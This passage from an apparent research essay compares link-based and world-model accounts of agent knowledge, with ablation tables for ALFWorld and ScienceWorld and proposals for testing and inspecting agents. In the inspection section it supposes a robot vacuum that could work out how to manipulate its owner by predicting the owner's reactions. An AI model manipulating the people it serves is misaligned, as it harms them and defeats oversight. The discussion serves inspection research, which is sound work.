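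| Memory | ALFWorld (134 tasks) | ScienceWorld (90 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 56.7 | 38.9 | 47.8 |
| planner only | 49.3 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| world model only | 68.7 | 36.7 | 52.7 |
| both | 65.7 | 46.7 | 56.2 |

World-model memory alone helped with the household tasks, and planner memory alone helped with the science tasks. Some of these differences are small, since planner memory's gain in ScienceWorld is five more tasks. Every version predicts outcomes before acting, so the table shows which kind of experience is worth adding to such an agent, but not whether an agent does better with links or a model than without them.

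The full agent did much better than the other agents in ALFWorld, where ReAct solved 20.1% of tasks and the best competing agent solved 32.8%. In ScienceWorld, those two solved 31.1% and 36.7%. Comparing possible actions explains only a small part of the full agent's lead, because an agent that considered one action at a time still solved 60.4% of tasks in ALFWorld and 43.3% in ScienceWorld. The full agent also led in both simulations with GPT-5.4-mini, but with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B it came second to ReAct in ScienceWorld. It took 6.7 seconds per step, compared with half a second for ReAct.

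### What would count as finding links

Links are easy to tell from predictions when an agent stores the two as text in separate files. Inside a network, we would need a test that gives different results for each. We could, for example, alter a single stored consequence and see how many goals the change affects.

Suppose our robot runs on a network and sometimes has to get into the lab itself, and sometimes has to unlock the door for a colleague. Researchers find the activations or weights that store the result of unlocking, and change them so that unlocking appears to do nothing. If the robot uses one shared model, it should stop fetching the key for either goal. If it has a separate link for each goal, it should stop fetching the key for only one of them. If changing the stored result never affects what the robot does, it may be running on a plain policy or a habit. The test can't distinguish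 a model from links that share one stored result, because such links are the same as the operators planners use.

The Sokoban studies could not run such a test, because their agents had only one kind of goal.

Current methods seem biased towards finding representations of state. A simulator can supply the position of every box at every moment, so labelled examples for a probe are easy to produce. Labelling a link from a goal to an action is harder, because researchers have to know what the agent would do in the same state with a different goal. Probes can also find only the features researchers think to look for, and most read activations, whereas the Sokoban network's knowledge of what pushes do is in its weights.

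Researchers can correct for this bias. Bush and colleagues probed for future actions instead of present positions, and Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels without deciding in advance what each should represent, though 21 remained unexplained. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies that found networks for Othello and arithmetic relying on "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. These are closer to a collection of links or habits than to a coherent model. But failing to find a coherent model is not evidence of links, because a network may contain neither.

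### What to look for inside an agent

Flint gives inspection as one reason to study knowledge, as do Richens and colleagues. On the link account, an inspector should look for complete links from goals to actions. In the Sokoban network, this means reading the route channels, which show where the boxes will go next. In a language-model agent, it means checking whether the conditions of the stored workflows still hold. *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that a stored procedure leaves out the evidence that justified it and may become unsafe when the environment changes. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), almost no system rechecks a procedure when reusing it.

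On the world-model account, an inspector should check what the agent predicts about actions it has never taken, including ones that serve goals it doesn't have yet. Flint's robot vacuum cleaner might have no routine for manipulating its owner, yet it could work one out if it could predict how the owner would react to whatever it did. A list of its current links from goals to actions would not reveal this. But an inspector who looks only at the world model may overestimate the agent, since the agents that Qian and colleagues tested had a perfect simulator and often did worse with it than without it.

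Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, recommend storing an agent's world model outside the language model, so that developers have something specific to examine. They also propose a behavioural test, in which repeating a failed call counts as model-free behaviour, while identifying the type of error and changing strategy counts as model-based. The second half of this test is doubtful, because an agent could pass it with a link such as "if access is denied, ask for permission".

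Readable files are also an incomplete guide to what an agent knows. With both memories switched off, the agent built by Lu and colleagues still solved 76 of the 134 household tasks, using only what was in the language model and the harness. Deleting a workflow may therefore leave the ability intact, and an accurate file may have no effect on what the agent does. An inspector can test whether a file matters by changing an entry and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes, as Bush and colleagues did with activations.
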